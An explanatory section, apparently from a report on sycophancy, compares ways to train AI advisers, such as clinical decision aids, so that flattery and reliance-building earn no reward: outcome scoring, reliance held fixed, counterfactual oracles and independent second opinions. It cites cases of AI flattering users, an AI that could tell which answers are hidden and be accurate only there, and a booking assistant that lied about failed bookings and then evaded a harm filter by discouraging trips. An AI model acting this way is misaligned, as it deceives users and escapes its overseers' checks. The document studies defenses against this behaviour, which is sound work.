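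Waiting for outcomes makes training slow, and outcomes depend on much besides the advice. If one version of an adviser leads to good outcomes in 50% of cases and another in 55%, a developer would need results from about 1,600 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An adviser rewarded for outcomes also earns more reward when people follow its advice, provided that advice is better than their own choice. The method can therefore reward flattery that gets good advice accepted, although it removes the reward for flattery that leads to worse decisions.

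#### Giving no credit for changes in reliance

A developer can remove that remaining reward by scoring advice as if people's willingness to follow it had stayed the same. This method applies the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues, which exclude whatever an AI achieves through a variable it shouldn't exploit.

In the hundred cases from earlier, the clinician gets 80 right alone and the AI gets 85. If she follows the AI in a random half of their disagreements, the team gets 82.5 right on average. A more flattering version of the AI gets only 84.5 right, but she follows it in 60% of disagreements.

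| | Plain adviser | Flattering adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by the team | 82.5 | 82.7 |
| Score with reliance held at 50% | 82.5 | 82.25 |

Training on outcomes favors the flattering version, while training with reliance held fixed favors the plain one. With the plain version, the team in the example makes 0.2 fewer correct decisions per hundred. That loss may be worth accepting if flattery would later lead her to accept advice she should reject.

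Advice works by changing what people believe, so an objective that excluded every effect through the user's beliefs would give no credit for useful advice. The developer should credit changes in what the clinician believes about the patient, but not changes in how readily she defers to the AI. These effects are hard to separate because a single sentence can have both.

Farquhar and colleagues' test used a simulated recommender, but Mahmood and colleagues' experiment with photos offers indirect evidence from real people. The retrained AI received no reward for gaining influence but still helped people more than the standard AI did. The sessions were too short to show whether reliance would have grown.

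Language models are also trained in several stages, and this objective removes the incentive only in the stages that use it. A model that learned to seek approval in an earlier stage could keep doing so.

#### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), whom Oberman cites among the early work on question-answering AIs, proposed what they called a counterfactual oracle. The system occasionally hides the AI's answer from everyone until the truth is known. Only those answers count toward the AI's reward:

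reward = accuracy of the answer, if nobody read it

reward = 0, if somebody did

An unread answer can't persuade anyone or change the outcome. If the AI can't tell in advance which answers the system will hide, its best strategy is to make every answer as accurate as it can. This removes the reward for flattery, building reliance, and making predictions that come true because people believed them.

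Training on old medical records has a similar advantage, but hiding the AI's answers also lets it keep learning after its release. A trial that runs an AI for patients in the control group without showing its answers would produce suitable data.

When following the AI's advice would improve decisions, hiding it leads to more wrong ones. Suppose a clinic hides the AI's answers in 2% of 10,000 visits, and following the AI would raise the share of correct decisions from 80% to 85%. Hiding those 200 answers would then lead to about ten more wrong decisions. The clinic could exclude emergencies, but the AI would then receive no training on them. The clinic also has to find out the correct answer in every hidden case, including those where the clinician suspected nothing and would not have ordered a test.

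The method works better for predictions than for plans. A later scan can show whether an infant had a heart defect. But if the clinician never saw a recommendation to try a different drug, her patient's recovery doesn't show whether that drug would have worked. The AI could still predict how the patient will do without its advice and leave the choice of treatment to her.

This approach is also weak if the AI can recognize which answers the system will hide, because it could then be accurate only in those cases, and the reward would not encourage accuracy in the answers that people read. Højmark and colleagues raise a similar worry that models that follow their grader may behave unpredictably when no grader is present.

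#### Independent second opinions

A second adviser can reveal what the first left out. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattering replies were less likely than critical ones to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A second adviser told to present the other side would supply that point of view.

A second opinion helps less when both advisers make the same mistakes. If each wrongly takes the user's side in 51% of cases, the average for the 11 models, both do so in 26% of cases when their errors are unrelated and in 51% when they always err together. When both are wrong, their agreement looks like confirmation to the user. In Gor and colleagues' quiz tournaments, teams usually failed to adopt a correct AI answer when another AI had repeated their own mistake. Models trained on similar ratings may well all tend to flatter people, so a useful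 second opinion may have to come from a person or from an AI trained differently.

If a second adviser competes with the first for the user's approval, both have a reason to flatter her. Even an adviser whose goal is the correct decision can gain by exaggerating to offset a rival, as in Liu and Sinchaisri's model. It is safer to reward the second adviser for accuracy, whether or not the user prefers its answer.

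During training, Williams and colleagues used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it judged harmful, so that good ratings for harmful replies no longer counted. This often reduced bad behavior, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. The booking assistant stopped lying about its failed bookings and instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather, a tactic the second model was less likely to recognize as harmful.
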